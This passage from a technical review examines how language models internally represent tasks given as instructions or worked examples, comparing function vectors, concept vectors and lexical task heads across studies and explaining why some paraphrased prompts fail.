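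Davidson and colleagues anticipate part of this objection, pointing out that the median effect over all heads is larger on instruction prompts, so example prompts do not produce uniformly larger effects. But the median head changes the probability of the correct answer by about a thousandth of a percentage point at most, so the median is weak evidence about the few heads that matter. The direction of the asymmetry therefore remains uncertain.

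### Whether the two vectors carry different information

Adding the instruction vector and the example vector together raised accuracy above what either achieved alone in three of the four main models. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B was again the exception. Each vector may carry something the other lacks, which would help explain why people often put both an instruction and examples in a prompt.

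Adding two vectors is also a larger intervention than adding one, so as a control, Davidson and colleagues added the same vector twice. In some models this worked about as well as adding two different vectors. The advantage of using different vectors was clearer at the best layers and when the vectors were tested on the type of prompt they had not come from. The gain seems to come partly from the larger intervention and partly from the different information in the two vectors, but the experiment doesn't show how much each contributes.

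Averaging the vectors instead of adding them avoids the doubling. In *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024) averaged task vectors rather than function vectors. They tested Idefics2, a model that accepts images as well as text, on six tasks such as giving an animal's Latin name. An instruction's vector, inserted while the model processed an image, worked about as well as a vector from five text examples. The average of the two beat the five-example vector by 18 percent.

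Luo and colleagues suggest that the instruction defines the task in general terms and the examples clarify the form of the answer. The average could also have worked better because it was less noisy. A vector from five examples partly reflects which five the researchers chose, and averaging it with any other good vector for the same task reduces that influence. Averaging two vectors from separate sets of examples would show how much of the gain comes from noise reduction.

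### Similar states from different heads

Luo and colleagues conclude that instructions and examples lead to similar task vectors. This seems to contradict Davidson and colleagues, but both results can hold because different heads can write the same thing into the residual stream. Suppose head A adds (2, 1) to the state only when the prompt contains examples, and head B adds (2, 1) only when it contains an instruction. The two prompt types then produce the same task vector, even though they share no active heads.

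Instruction task vectors can also replace one task with another. When Luo and colleagues inserted them into prompts that asked a different question about an image, Idefics2 attempted the new task 36 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent when they put the new instruction in the system prompt instead. For creative requests, such as inventing a book title, the rates were 65 percent with the vector and 6 percent with the system prompt. The vector must therefore specify the task well enough to sometimes override a written request, though it need not match the vector from examples in every respect.

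Davidson and colleagues studied only function vectors and left task vectors to later work. They also state that their method found no common representation, but that they can't prove none exists. A 2026 reply by Yang and colleagues shows why that caution was justified. Yang and colleagues selected heads whose outputs describe the task in words and found that instructions and examples share 73 percent of these heads on average. They treat these heads as a partial mechanism alongside function vectors.

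### What changes after pretraining

Instruction vectors worked better in models trained further after pretraining. The developers of OLMo-2 released the seven-billion-parameter model at four stages: after pretraining, supervised fine-tuning on sample responses, training on preferences between responses, and reinforcement learning. Vectors from examples worked at every stage. Instruction vectors improved after supervised fine-tuning and again after preference training, but reinforcement learning made little difference.

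Better task performance can't explain much of this improvement. With its five best instructions, the base OLMo-2 model averaged 82 percent and the final model averaged 84 percent. The later training seems to have changed where or how the model represents an instruction more than its ability to follow one. In the Llama models, the heads that appear only on the instruction list were several layers deeper than the example heads before this training, and at almost the same depth after it. But the number of heads that appear on both lists did not change, so the two mechanisms did not merge.

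Base models can also use instruction vectors that are hard to extract from the base models themselves. Davidson and colleagues added vectors from the further-trained versions to the corresponding base models. In three of the base models, accuracy rose almost to the level that the same vectors produced in their original models. The Llama-3.2 base models gained little or got slightly worse.

### What follows for paraphrases

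Davidson and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between average activations under short instructions, long instructions and examples, using the heads on both lists. The activations under short and long instructions resembled each other more than either resembled those under examples. "Identify the administrative center" and a full sentence about where a country's government sits are very different texts, so the result is some evidence that rewording an instruction changes the representation less than switching to examples does.

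The size of this difference is hard to judge without knowing how similar the activations for different tasks are. Luo and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.58 between mismatched task vectors when they compared vision-language models with the language models they were built from. If the baseline is that high, a similarity of 0.7 between two wordings would be weak evidence of a shared representation. Prompts with short and long instructions also share a layout, since neither includes worked examples, and this alone could make their activations more alike.

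Bigoulaeva and colleagues tested paraphrases more directly. They used two pairs of tasks and collected 200 rewordings of each instruction. The tasks in a pair shared the same inputs, such as adjectives for which the model had to give either the comparative or the antonym. From the model's state at the instruction's last token, a linear classifier identified the task with more than 98 percent accuracy on rewordings it had not seen. This also worked in base models, so these models distinguish the tasks without being trained to follow instructions.

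The classifier needs only some consistent difference between the tasks, which could be just a trace of words like "opposite". The states for two paraphrases might still differ in ways that affect later layers, and Bigoulaeva and colleagues did not swap states between paraphrases to check.

The position of the task information may also vary with the wording. One of Bigoulaeva and colleagues' instructions was "Given an animal, state whether or not it can fly", followed by a sentence asking for "yes" or "no". When they traced the strongest routes from each token to the answer in the one-billion-parameter models, more routes started at the full stop after the first sentence than at the end of the instruction. A paraphrase that puts the answer format first could move the task information to another token. Comparing last tokens would then show a difference even if the model represented the task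 in the same way for both wordings.

These studies provide little evidence about paraphrases that fail. Davidson and colleagues kept only five of up to 200 candidate wordings of each length, and averaged activations only over prompts that the model answered correctly. Some discarded candidates were not paraphrases. For the task of picking the odd word out of a list, one candidate asked for an adverb or adjective and another for a verb. But selecting by accuracy also removes genuine paraphrases that the model misreads, as does the filter that Todd and colleagues used.

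Accuracy varied even among the selected wordings. The base version of Llama-3.2-3B scored 77 percent with the best instruction for each task and 71 percent on average over the best five. Each vector combines all five, so it can't show whether the weaker wordings produced different activations. Researchers could test this by having people confirm which of the rejected wordings ask for the same task, then extracting a separate vector from each of those, including cases where the model answers incorrectly.

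## Does the model hold a version of the task that ignores format?

Davidson and colleagues presented the task as either a description or a list of examples. Opiełka and colleagues always used worked examples, but varied the language of the prompt and the form of the answer. They asked whether any attention heads represent a relation such as "opposite of" in the same way across these changes, and whether those same heads make the model answer correctly.

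They chose seven relations: antonyms, synonyms, categories, causes and effects, translations, past tenses and plurals. Each relation came in three formats, shown here with shortened prompts for antonyms.

| Format | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | happy → sad, big → |
| Open-ended, another language | heureux → triste, grande → |
| Multiple-choice, English | happy: (a) funny (b) sad → (b), big: (a) small (b) smart → |

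The real open-ended prompts had five examples, and the other language was French or Spanish. The multiple-choice prompts had three examples with four options each, and the wrong options were correct answers to other questions about the same relation. Each relation had 50 prompts in each format, for a total of 1,050. The models were Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 72 billion.

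### Ranking heads by what makes their outputs similar

Opiełka and colleagues ranked every head twice. The first ranking used the causal indirect effect, averaged over all three formats, and its top heads supply the function vectors. The second used representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience. As Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, explain, RSA describes a brain or a model by how far apart its responses to different stimuli are. For one attention head, the analysis has four steps:

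1. Run the model on every prompt and record the head's output at the last token.
2. Compute the cosine similarity of the outputs for every pair of prompts. These numbers form the similarity matrix.
3. Build a second matrix of the same size, with a 1 where two prompts share a relation and a 0 where they don't.
4. Correlate the two matrices, counting each pair once.

Suppose there are only four prompts, one for antonyms and one for categories in each of two formats. They form six pairs. For each pair, the table lists the entries of both matrices and of a third matrix that marks whether the two prompts share a format. It covers two heads, and their similarities are invented.

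| Pair of prompts | Same relation | Same format | First head | Second head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym open-ended, antonym multiple-choice | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Category open-ended, category multiple-choice | 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Antonym open-ended, category open-ended | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Antonym multiple-choice, category multiple-choice | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Antonym open-ended, category multiple-choice | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
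| Antonym multiple-choice, category open-ended | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The correlation is Spearman's, which replaces each value by its rank. For the first head, the two pairs that share a relation have ranks 6 and 5. In the "same relation" column, the four zeros tie at rank 2.5 and the two ones at 5.5. Both sets of ranks average 3.5. The products of the deviations sum to 12, and the squared deviations sum to 17.5 for the head and 12 for the column, so the correlation is 12 / √(17.5 × 12) ≈ 0.83. The ties in the column rule out a score of 1, so this is the highest possible here. The same calculation with the "same format" column gives 0. For the second head, the scores are reversed, with 0 for relation and 0.83 for format.

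The second head still carries some information about the relation. When the formats differ, its outputs are slightly more alike for the same relation (0.15 and 0.10) than for different relations (0.00 and 0.05). A low score therefore means that the similarity between outputs depends mainly on something other than the relation, though the relation may still have a small effect.

The real analysis had 550,725 pairs, but each prompt appears in 1,049 of them, so the pairs are far from independent. Yuan and Su (2026) warn in *Beyond Language* that significance tests on RSA scores can't treat such pairs as independent. This matters less here because Opiełka and colleagues used the scores only to rank heads. They then summed the outputs of the heads with the highest relation scores to get a concept vector.

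### What the two kinds of vector group together

In Llama-3.1-70B, function vectors clustered by format. Vectors from the same type of format, open-ended or multiple-choice, had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, while vectors for the same relation in different types had a similarity near zero. Concept vectors clustered by relation across all the formats, but they still reflected format somewhat, with an average similarity of 0.55 within a type.

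Function vectors depend much more on whether prompts are open-ended or multiple-choice than on their language. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025), an earlier study of five relations, found that function vectors for antonyms and categories clustered by relation in both languages when the prompts were open-ended, but that the multiple-choice vectors for both relations clustered together. Other work also finds that function vectors carry over between languages. *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (Xue, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports similarities of 0.94 to 0.96 for emotion detection in Qwen3-8B, and *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors* (Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues, 2026) finds useful transfer between target languages in translation.

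The two rankings also pick out different heads, although the heads lie in similar layers.

| Model | Shared among the top 5 | Top 20 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 1 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 4 | 39 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0 | 1 | 13 |

The separation is clear only among the top heads. Two random lists of 100 heads would share about ten in Llama-3.1-8B and two in Llama-3.1-70B, so the longer lists overlap about three times as much as chance predicts. But most heads have a causal effect close to zero, so the lower part of that ranking is fairly arbitrary. Yang and colleagues found that their lexical task heads are also mostly different from function vector heads. Researchers could test whether lexical task heads are largely the same as concept vector heads by comparing the two lists in one model.

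The function vectors may cluster by format because multiple-choice prompts call for a letter and open-ended prompts call for a word. Opiełka and colleagues tested this by listing the options without letters, so that the model had to write out the chosen word. The multiple-choice function vectors still formed their own cluster, so the letter can't be the whole cause. However, the model still had to take its answer from a list in the prompt. In the 2025 study, they found that function vector heads were especially sensitive to whether the model had to find the answer in the prompt or produce it.

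### How much near-orthogonality proves

Opiełka and colleagues conclude that a function vector represents something like "antonym in multiple-choice format" rather than "antonym". They reason that if the vectors shared a representation of the relation, it should show up in their cosine similarity. But if the format component is large, the cosine similarity can be low even when the vectors share a small relation component. In this invented example, the four numbers stand for antonym, category, open-ended and multiple-choice.

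| Prompt | Function vector |
|---|---|
| Antonym, open-ended | (1, 0, 9, 0) |
| Antonym, multiple-choice | (1, 0, 0, 9) |
| Category, open-ended | (0, 1, 9, 0) |

The two antonym vectors have a cosine similarity of 1/82, or about 0.01, although both mark antonyms in exactly the same way. The two open-ended vectors represent different relations, but their similarity is 81/82, or about 0.99.

Their control experiment suggests that real function vector heads have a shared part like this. They took a head's average output in one format and inserted it into a spoiled prompt in another. Outputs from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of the correct open-ended English answer by up to 0.23, so they must contain something useful about the relation. In the other direction, the increase was at most 0.02. Across all six combinations of formats, none of the top five heads was a concept vector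 head, so patching within a single format doesn't explain why concept vector heads are missing from the first ranking.

Yuan and Su found a comparable mixture in whole residual-stream states. They wrote 18 reasoning concepts, such as the rule "if A then B; A; therefore B", in English, Chinese, French, Python, mathematical notation and structured steps, and gave the texts to five models of 1.6 to 8 billion parameters. RSA scores were 0.43 to 0.53 for surface form and 0.10 to 0.20 for concept. They then averaged each concept's states over the forms and kept the ten directions along which these averages differed most. Within those directions, the concept score was two to three times higher and the form score was close to zero. Averaging over forms makes some improvement inevitable, but the directions also worked for concepts left out of the averaging. The parallel with task instructions is loose,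 because the texts state reasoning and don't ask the model to perform a task.

### Steering a prompt that mixes two tasks

To test whether concept vectors affect behaviour, Opiełka and colleagues wrote prompts containing three examples of one relation, such as antonyms, and two of English-to-French translation, followed by a new English word. Without intervention, the models tend to continue with the word's French translation. The researchers added a vector for the first relation to the last token's state and measured how the probability of each possible next token changed.

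For "salty", Llama-3.1-70B assigned a 49 percent probability to the beginning of the French translation and 2 percent to "sweet". The table shows how adding antonym vectors from each format changed these probabilities, in percentage points.

| Format the vector came from | Largest gain with the function vector | Gain for "sweet" with the concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet", +56 | +49 |
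| Open-ended, French | "su", the beginning of a French word, +31 | +54 |
| Multiple-choice | an opening bracket, +53 | +35 |

The function vector was slightly stronger when its format matched the prompt. When the formats differed, it pushed the answer towards the wrong language or layout, whereas the concept vector still promoted the English antonym. At least in the larger models, the foreign-language part of a function vector isn't specific to one language. Vectors from Spanish prompts pushed the answer towards French almost as strongly as vectors from French prompts did.

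The same trade-off appeared across the other relations, though less neatly. Function vectors usually had the larger effect when the formats matched, and concept vectors more often kept a positive effect when they didn't. Opiełka and colleagues also compared the full set of next-token probabilities after adding a matched vector and a mismatched one, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two sets are identical. Concept vectors had the lower divergence, particularly for multiple-choice. This measure favors weak vectors, because two vectors that do nothing have a divergence of 0. The "salty" example is more convincing because the concept vectors have large effects there.

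Another test used examples that mixed Spanish antonyms with Spanish-to-English translations. Concept vectors taken from English prompts pushed the model towards the Spanish antonym, such as "muerto" (dead) for "vivo" (alive). So it seems that the vectors strengthen the task of giving the opposite, while the rest of the prompt determines the language.

The choice of heads may affect how well concept vectors transfer from multiple-choice prompts. The 2026 experiments used one to five heads, depending on the model, and multiplied the vectors by 10 or 15. Opiełka and colleagues chose the settings that had the best average effect across formats on antonym prompts, so antonyms are a favourable case. In their 2025 study, they built concept vectors from three heads selected on fewer relations. Vectors from French prompts worked as well as those from English prompts, but vectors from multiple-choice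 prompts had almost no effect.

Concept vectors also do little when nothing in the prompt shows the task. In the 2025 study, on prompts without examples, function vectors reached about 50 percent accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B and 58 percent in Llama-3.1-70B, while concept vectors reached 14 percent and 2 percent. Concept vectors had the same weakness in the 2026 study. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that function vectors can start a task, whereas concept vectors can only strengthen one the prompt has already introduced.

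### How the two kinds of head might relate

In the 2025 study, the concept vector for an open-ended prompt sometimes matched the correct relation even when the model gave a wrong answer. Conversely, Llama-3.1-70B was 98 percent accurate at naming the previous or next item in familiar lists such as the days of the week, although no head represented "previous" and "next" consistently across different kinds of sequence. The highest RSA score for those two relations was 0.16, compared with 0.75 for verbal relations such as antonyms. A model can therefore do a task well even when this method finds no format-independent representation of it.

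Opiełka and colleagues offer two hypotheses:

- Concept vector heads detect the relation and function vector heads carry it out, so the second group uses information from the first.
- The two groups work independently, and concept vector heads belong to a backup circuit, a partly redundant route to the same answer.

In favour of the second, they point out that both groups of heads lie in similar layers, which suggests that they work in parallel, and that activation patching did not identify the concept vector heads. But patching is a poor test of heads that only strengthen a task already present. The causal indirect effect is measured on spoiled prompts, in which the examples no longer show any relation. Concept vectors hardly work there, so their heads could contribute to ordinary prompts and still score close to zero.

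A more direct test is to remove heads while the model processes intact prompts. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, did this in 17 models of 3 to 72 billion parameters, on a task where the model completes patterns such as AAABAAA. They ranked heads by similar methods and set their outputs to zero, starting with the highest-ranked in each list. Removing function vector heads lowered accuracy by up to 42.6 percentage points more than removing the same number of random heads. For concept vector heads, the extra loss reached 20.7 points.

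So concept vector heads apparently contribute to performance, at least on that task. The evidence is weaker for the few heads that make up a concept vector, because the 20.7-point loss came after Pinier and colleagues removed 19.5 percent of all heads, which would be about 1,000 in Llama-3.1-70B. A set that large probably includes some function vector heads. Also, the random heads came from all layers, so part of the loss may reflect the importance of the layers where concept vector heads are common.

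No one has decisively tested either hypothesis. If concept vector heads supply the relation to function vector heads, disabling the concept vector heads should change the output of the function vector heads in later layers. If concept vector heads are a backup, they should matter more when the function vector heads are disabled.

### From multiple-choice prompts to paraphrases

The near-orthogonal function vectors seem to conflict with Nadaf's finding that vectors usually transfer well between open-ended templates. The main difference is what the model has to produce. Nadaf's eight templates for a task all call for the same short answer, such as "cold" for "hot". A multiple-choice prompt calls for a letter, and the right letter depends on the order of the options.

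The multiple-choice format also adds a step to the computation, in which the model converts its chosen option into a letter. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, trained classifiers on the internal states of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B as the models answered four-option questions. The classifiers could predict which option the model would choose just after the last option, before the prompt reached "Answer:". They could predict the letter only near the point where the model had to write it. When Wong and colleagues shuffled the letters but kept the options in order, the early signal followed the option and the late signal followed the letter.

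If the prompts in Opiełka and colleagues' study work the same way, the model may have already picked the opposite of "big" by the last token of a multiple-choice prompt and only need to find its letter. In an open-ended prompt, it still has to produce the opposite at that point. Function vectors come from the last token, so they would differ between the formats even if the model had recognised the same relation in both. This would also help explain why inserting open-ended outputs at the last token hardly improved multiple-choice answers.

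The extraction methods differ too. Nadaf's subtraction removes much of what the template contributes, but Opiełka and colleagues summed the heads' outputs without subtracting anything, so the format's contribution stays in the vector. In the invented example above, subtracting each format's average over the two relations would leave the two antonym vectors identical. Recomputing the real similarities after this subtraction would show how much of the near-orthogonality comes from a component that all relations share.

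A paraphrase usually doesn't change the form of the answer. "Give the antonym" and "Name the opposite" both call for one word, so their function vectors should differ less than those of an open-ended and a multiple-choice prompt. A rewording that also asks for a letter, a full sentence or a reply in French could make a larger difference. This is an inference, because the prompts used to compute the concept vectors all conveyed the relation through worked examples. None contained an instruction that named the task, so different wordings of one were not compared.

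In the 2025 study, concept vectors from Llama-3.1-70B clustered by surface form when the prompt had one example, and by relation only when it had two or more. The clustering by relation therefore may not carry over to an instruction on its own, which comes with no examples. The same RSA procedure could test paraphrases directly, with several wordings of each instruction in place of the three formats.

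## Why can one wording fail when the task signal is shared?

Many studies of task representations leave out prompts that fail, but Yang and colleagues compared them with prompts that succeed. They found that accuracy on antonym questions varied fourfold across five instructions and lists of worked examples of various lengths. Their explanation is that the different wordings activate many of the same attention heads, but some activate them too weakly to steer the answer.

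On some of the 17 simple tasks studied, the wordings differ in more than style. For naming a musician's instrument, five of the six templates list guitar, piano, violin and trumpet as the options, while the other is just "The instrument {X} plays is the". "Output the synonym of the question" could be read as asking for a synonym of the word "question". An accuracy gap between templates like these doesn't necessarily mean that the model is sensitive to paraphrase, so the antonym wordings are a better test.

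### Heads that name the task

To find the shared heads, Yang and colleagues applied the logit lens to each attention head's output at the last token. This gives a ranking of vocabulary words for every head. On antonym prompts, some heads have "opposite" or "reverse" near the top. The procedure for identifying a lexical task head has three steps:

1. Write a list of words that describe the task.
2. Count a head as naming the task on a given prompt if at least one of its top ten words is on the list.
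3. Call it a lexical task head for instructions if it names the task on at least 10 percent of the instruction prompts. Do the same separately for prompts with examples.

Retrieval heads, which produce answers such as "Tokyo", have to pass the same test with the correct answer in place of the word list.

A head could produce "city" on "The capital city of Japan is" by copying the word from the instruction. All six instructions for the capital-city task contain "capital", which is on the list for that task. Copying explains the antonym results less easily, because only one of the six antonym instructions contains a listed word. The antonym list contains "opposite", "opposing", "reverse" and a Chinese character with a similar meaning, but not "antonym", so the head that produces "opposite" on "The antonym of push is" must do more than repeat the prompt. Prompts with examples also help test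 for copying, because "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:" never mentions cities or capitals.

The criterion is loose, because a head can fail on nine prompts out of ten and still qualify, and some of the listed words are broad. The list for musical instruments includes "device" and "apparatus", and the one for sports includes "game". Yang and colleagues wrote the lists themselves, then had three language models write their own as a check. The new lists picked out comparable heads, so the results don't seem to depend on one group's choice of words. But the task must have a short name. A head that represents "make this politer without changing the legal terms" might produce no recognisable word, and the method would then miss it.

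### What the wordings share

The lexical task heads for instructions and for examples overlap by 73 percent on average, counting only prompts that the model answered correctly. Unrelated tasks often use different heads, while similar tasks share many. Some of that sharing is guaranteed because similar tasks can have similar word lists. For example, the lists for naming a park's country and a landmark's country are almost the same, so a head that produces "country" on both kinds of prompt will count for both tasks.

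The 73 percent figure compares instructions with examples, not one instruction with another. Yang and colleagues pooled the wordings before applying the 10 percent threshold, which could hide differences between paraphrases. Suppose there are five wordings with 20 prompts each. A head that names the task on every prompt in wording A but on no others would score 20 percent overall and qualify. A head that does the same only for wording B would also qualify. Both heads would be on the list for instructions, although neither names the task under both wordings.

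The patching experiment described in the first section, in which outputs from different wordings had similar effects, is better evidence about paraphrases than Nadaf's transfer study. It also included a control that the transfer study lacked, using outputs from prompts about a country's currency. If the outputs carried only a general signal to give a short answer, those from the currency prompts would have worked just as well. They did not have the same effect, even though the capital and currency tasks share some heads.

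Activating the lexical task heads recovered between 10 and 90 percent of performance across the 17 tasks. On a task at the bottom of that range, either other components carry most of the task information or the averaged outputs leave out something important. A shared lexical signal could explain only a small part of the model's behaviour on such a task.

Base models also have these heads, though for most tasks they have fewer than the versions trained to follow instructions. The heads' locations largely overlap between the two kinds of model, and their causal effects are comparable. By contrast, the function vectors that Davidson and colleagues extracted from instructions worked much better in the instruction-trained models. The model's ability to name a task internally therefore seems to depend less on instruction training than those vectors do.

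### How a weak signal could cause a large drop

Accuracy can differ fourfold between wordings even if they all share the same task signal. A model's output depends on which answer scores highest, and a small change in the signal can change which one does.

Suppose the prompt asks who made the Bluesmobile. General associations give the film title a score of 3 and Dodge, the correct answer, a score of 1. A task signal of strength s adds 4s to Dodge's score, so Dodge outscores the film title only if s is above 0.5. A wording that produces a strength of 0.4 raises Dodge's score to 2.6, and the model answers with the film title. A wording that produces a strength of 0.6 raises it to 3.4, and the model answers correctly. Cosine similarity would not distinguish the two signals, because they differ only in strength.

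Thresholds differ between questions. Suppose that out of 100 questions, 20 need a signal strength below 0.4, 60 need between 0.4 and 0.6, and 20 need more than 0.6. The weaker wording, at 0.4, then scores 20 percent and the stronger one, at 0.6, scores 80 percent, so a 50 percent increase in signal quadruples the accuracy.

On this account, a paraphrase can fail even though the model represents the right task. The retrieval heads still draw on what the model associates with the Bluesmobile, but nothing steers them strongly enough toward its maker.

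### Evidence that strength matters

Yang and colleagues first tested this account by comparing prompts that led to correct and incorrect answers. Prompts that led to correct answers tended to activate more of the shared heads, and the outputs of those heads were larger on average. They measured size by the length of the output vector, which includes everything the head writes, even if it is unrelated to the task. For example, if the first number in an output stands for the task and the second for something else, then (2, 4) is longer than (3, 1) but has a weaker task signal. The prompts may also differ in difficulty. If the model fails mostly on obscure products, a small output could reflect the product more than the wording. Comparing the same product under a successful and an unsuccessful wording would separate the effect of the wording from that of the product.

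The next test varied the number of worked examples. With more examples, more lexical task heads were active and their outputs were larger, and in 14 of the 17 tasks these increases accompanied higher accuracy. Coincidence is unlikely to explain that many. But adding examples changes much else in the prompt, including how clearly it shows the form of the answer, and any quantity that grows with the number of examples will correlate with accuracy if accuracy grows too. This test also provides little evidence about paraphrases, since the instruction doesn't change.

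In a stronger test, Yang and colleagues took prompts that had failed and replaced the outputs of the lexical task heads with averages from successful prompts, multiplied by a scaling factor. Accuracy started at zero because only failed prompts were included, and increasing the factor led the model to answer some of them correctly. On three harder tasks that required two steps, such as naming the capital of the country where a park is located, activating the heads for both steps recovered 12 to 50 percent of performance. In the coding experiment from the first section, the moderate multiplier made the model switch to Python 90 percent of the time. In one published example, the model still wrote a JavaScript function and put the Python inside it as comments.

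The repair shows that a strong signal in these heads can be enough to correct an answer. It doesn't show that the original signal was weak, because the researchers replaced it instead of amplifying it. In this invented example, the first number in each signal stands for the intended task and the second for another task:

| Reason for failure | Original signal | Original signal × 4 | After replacement |
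|---|---|---|---|
| Weak signal for the right task | (0.3, 0) | (1.2, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Signal for another task | (0, 1) | (0, 4) | (1, 0) |

Replacing the signal would repair both prompts. Amplifying the existing signal would repair only the prompt where it is weak and make the other one worse. Running both interventions on the same failed paraphrases would show how many fit the signal-strength explanation.

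When Yang and colleagues strengthened the lexical task heads, more retrieval heads had the correct answer among their top ten words, and each contributed more to that answer's final score. The final score is a sum of contributions from across the network, so some of them have to increase whenever the answer becomes more likely. This result shows that part of the increase comes from attention heads that retrieve facts about the input.

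*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a similar division between heads that recognise the task and heads that work out the answer. The recognition heads attend more to the answers in the worked examples, and the others attend more to the new input. A prompt that contains only an instruction has no example answers, so a lexical task head must get its information from somewhere else.

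### When another task competes

When the task signal is weak, the model can follow a loose association instead, like the one between the Bluesmobile and its film. It can also follow a different task, as when the pair "Hwasong-6: North Korea" led it to name the Bluesmobile's country instead of its maker.

To test this error further, Yang and colleagues wrote prompts that all contained the same misleading pair but ended in different products. The control prompts ended in the same products and had the same number of examples, but used clear pairs such as "Gmail: Google". Prompts with the misleading pair tended to activate fewer of the heads for "maker" and activated them more weakly, while the heads for "country" responded more strongly. The model was therefore worse at finding makers, and its internal signals had also moved towards a different task.

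The same pattern appeared in a task with no facts to retrieve. The model had to choose one number from a list of two. In the control prompts, the examples were [2, 5] → 2 and [3, 4] → 4, so the rule had to be "choose the even number". Reversing the second list to [4, 3] made "choose the first number" fit equally well. Accuracy at choosing the even number was 94 percent with the clear examples and 0 percent with the ambiguous ones. With only two numbers to choose from, a score of zero suggests that the model consistently chose the first number instead.

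The words that identify the even-number heads are weaker evidence than these scores, because they include "pair", "two" and "duo", which would describe any list of two numbers. But the clear and ambiguous prompts both contain such lists, so the lists can't explain why the ambiguous prompts activated fewer of these heads.

Whether either result counts as an error depends on the task the experimenter had in mind. A person who saw [2, 5] → 2 and [4, 3] → 4 could reasonably choose the first number. Yang and colleagues attribute competing representations to a poorly constructed prompt, and in both experiments the problem is in an example rather than an instruction. An instruction can be just as ambiguous. "Where does this product come from?" could be answered with a company or a country, so it isn't a paraphrase of "Which company makes this product?" Neither experiment includes a case where two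 instructions clearly have the same meaning but one activates a rival task.

### Several tasks at once

The competing-task account assumes a model can have more than one task active at once. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, tested this by mixing examples of different tasks in one prompt. In one set, some examples gave a country's capital, some its continent, and some its name in uppercase. Each task had 20 examples in random order. GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and Qwen-1.5 72B all gave substantial probability to the correct answers for at least two of the tasks.

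A model can favour one task even when the prompt supports several equally. When the examples were split equally among sums in numerals, English words, French words and Spanish words, Llama-3 70B gave the correct answer to 91 + 83 a probability of about 0.52 in numerals, 0.13 in English, 0.11 in French and 0.22 in Spanish. GPT-3.5 strongly favoured the capitals task over the other country tasks.

Xiong and colleagues suggest thinking of the output as a weighted sum over tasks:

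P(output | prompt) ≈ Σ P(output | task, prompt) × P(task | prompt)

They call this an oversimplification, but it shows how a model can perform the wrong task even when it rates the right one as more likely. Suppose the intended task is to name the maker of the Bluesmobile, and the model gives "name the maker" a probability of 0.6 and "name the country" 0.4. It isn't sure who made the car, so if it were naming makers, it would say "Dodge" with a probability of 0.5. If it were naming countries, it would say "America" with a probability of 0.9. Overall, "Dodge" has a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and "America" 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so "America" is the more likely answer. By the same arithmetic, a paraphrase that makes the intended task slightly less likely would reduce accuracy most on questions where the model is unsure of the answer.

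Inside Llama-3 8B, the task vectors from mixed prompts lay between the vectors of the separate tasks, at positions that roughly matched the mix of examples. Xiong and colleagues plotted them along two axes chosen to separate the tasks, so the vectors may differ in other ways that the plot hides. They also blended two task vectors directly and inserted the result into a bare prompt:

v = λv₁ + (1 − λ)v₂

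With λ between 0 and 1, the model gave probability to the answers for both tasks. But it gave more probability to irrelevant answers than it did with mixed examples, and the balance between the two tasks followed λ less closely. Blending therefore reproduces only part of the effect of a mixed prompt. The model usually settles on a single task once it has written its first token, so in a longer answer the tasks may compete only briefly.

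Mixed examples explicitly specify several tasks, whereas most instructions specify one. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning*, argue that tasks compete even when the prompt barely specifies one. Given "Donald Trump, label:", a model might answer "President" when the researcher wanted "Male". They propose that the model's internal state contains information for many possible labels, and that worked examples filter out what the task doesn't need.

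They tested the idea by training a filter for the last token's state:

h′ = h·W₁·W₂

W₁ reduces the state h to a few numbers, and W₂ expands these back to the original length. Later layers can't use anything W₁ drops. Filters that kept 0.7 percent of the dimensions raised accuracy from near zero to a high level on tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. W₂ also helped, because Cho and colleagues trained the filter on correct answers, which taught W₂ to turn the remaining information into the required words. When they switched the labels from "positive" and "negative" to "A" and "B", retraining W₂ alone gave an accuracy of 0.84, while retraining W₁ alone gave 0.

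Cho and colleagues then looked for the same filtering in ordinary prompts. As they added examples, a growing share of the variation between states fell within the directions that the trained filter keeps, and this share closely tracked accuracy. Instructions barely increased the share, even though they clearly improved accuracy. An instruction may therefore strengthen the intended task without filtering out competing ones, which would leave the answer more sensitive to small changes in wording. This is only a possibility, because they did not test paraphrases.

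Their account and the signal-strength account can both be true. In the Bluesmobile example, Dodge wins if the task signal rises or if the film's score falls. Together, the two accounts could also explain a result from Li and colleagues that seems to contradict the signal-strength account. In Gemma 3 models, task vectors tended to get shorter as the prompt included more examples, even though they became better at making the model perform the task. These vectors are whole residual-stream states, which contain much more than the outputs of the lexical task heads. If a state goes from (1, 5) to (3, 2), where the first number is the strength of the task signal, its length falls from 5.1 to 3.6 while the task signal triples. In some Qwen3 models the vectors got longer instead, so the length of the whole state doesn't reliably indicate the strength of the task signal.

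The filtering account covers fewer tasks than Yang and colleagues' explanation. It suits tasks that sort many inputs into a few categories, where most of the input's detail is unnecessary. To name a country's capital, the model has to keep the details that distinguish that country from others, because each country has its own capital. Cho and colleagues found no filter that improved on the unfiltered model for capitals, though one did help with naming people's professions.

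### Why the function-vector heads can still differ

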